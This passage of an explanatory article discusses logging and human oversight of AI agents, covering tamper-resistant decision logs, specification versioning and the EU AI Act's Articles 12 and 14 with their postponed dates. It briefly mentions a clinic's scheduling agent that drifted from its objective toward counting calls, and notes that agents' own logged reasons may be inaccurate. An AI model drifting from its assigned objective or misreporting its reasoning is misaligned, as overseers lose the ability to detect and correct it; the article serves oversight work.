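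Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a check can reveal a disagreement between specification and code without revealing which is wrong. Suppose the specification requires a user's session to expire after 30 minutes, but the program allows 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or someone may have decided on 60 and forgotten to update the specification. A log of authorised changes would usually show which happened.

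*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping numbered versions of such a specification, separate from any description of how the agent currently works. When something outside the team's control changes, such as the underlying model, the team can test the agent against the current version of the specification.

### What a log should contain

Agents' logs often list actions without the decisions behind them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record how an agent divided its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions, and to protect these records from tampering. Such a log could show the month the clinic's planner began to count calls and what it had read just before. But the log would be the agent's own account, and models don't always describe their reasons accurately.

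*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that vehicle makers already have to keep software traceable from end to end, while no equivalent rule covers agents in power grids, robotics or communication networks. It predicts that the first general requirement will come only after an accident, unless the industry agrees on a standard sooner.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log, containing full tasks, reasoning and personal data, is an attractive target for attackers. The clinic could permanently keep its log of changes to the objective, which needn't contain patient data, and delete the detailed record of the planner's actions after a limited time.

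### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 doesn't specifically mention changes of objective. The closest term is "substantial modification", which includes an unforeseen change that alters a system's intended purpose, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. But the intended purpose is the use the provider had in mind. A planner that starts to count phone calls is still scheduling appointments, so its intended purpose arguably hasn't changed, even though the clinic's objective has.

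*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It points out that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. That is a good reason to log roles, delegation and oversight, but Article 12 doesn't list them.

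The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require anyone to keep an original baseline. A manager could therefore have all these powers yet see no reason to use them because the monthly report still shows 1,000 appointments. The duty to enable people to notice anomalies arguably covers such a case, but the article doesn't state this explicitly.

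Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An appointment planner might not count as high-risk, in which case the clinic would have to decide whether to keep a baseline and a log.
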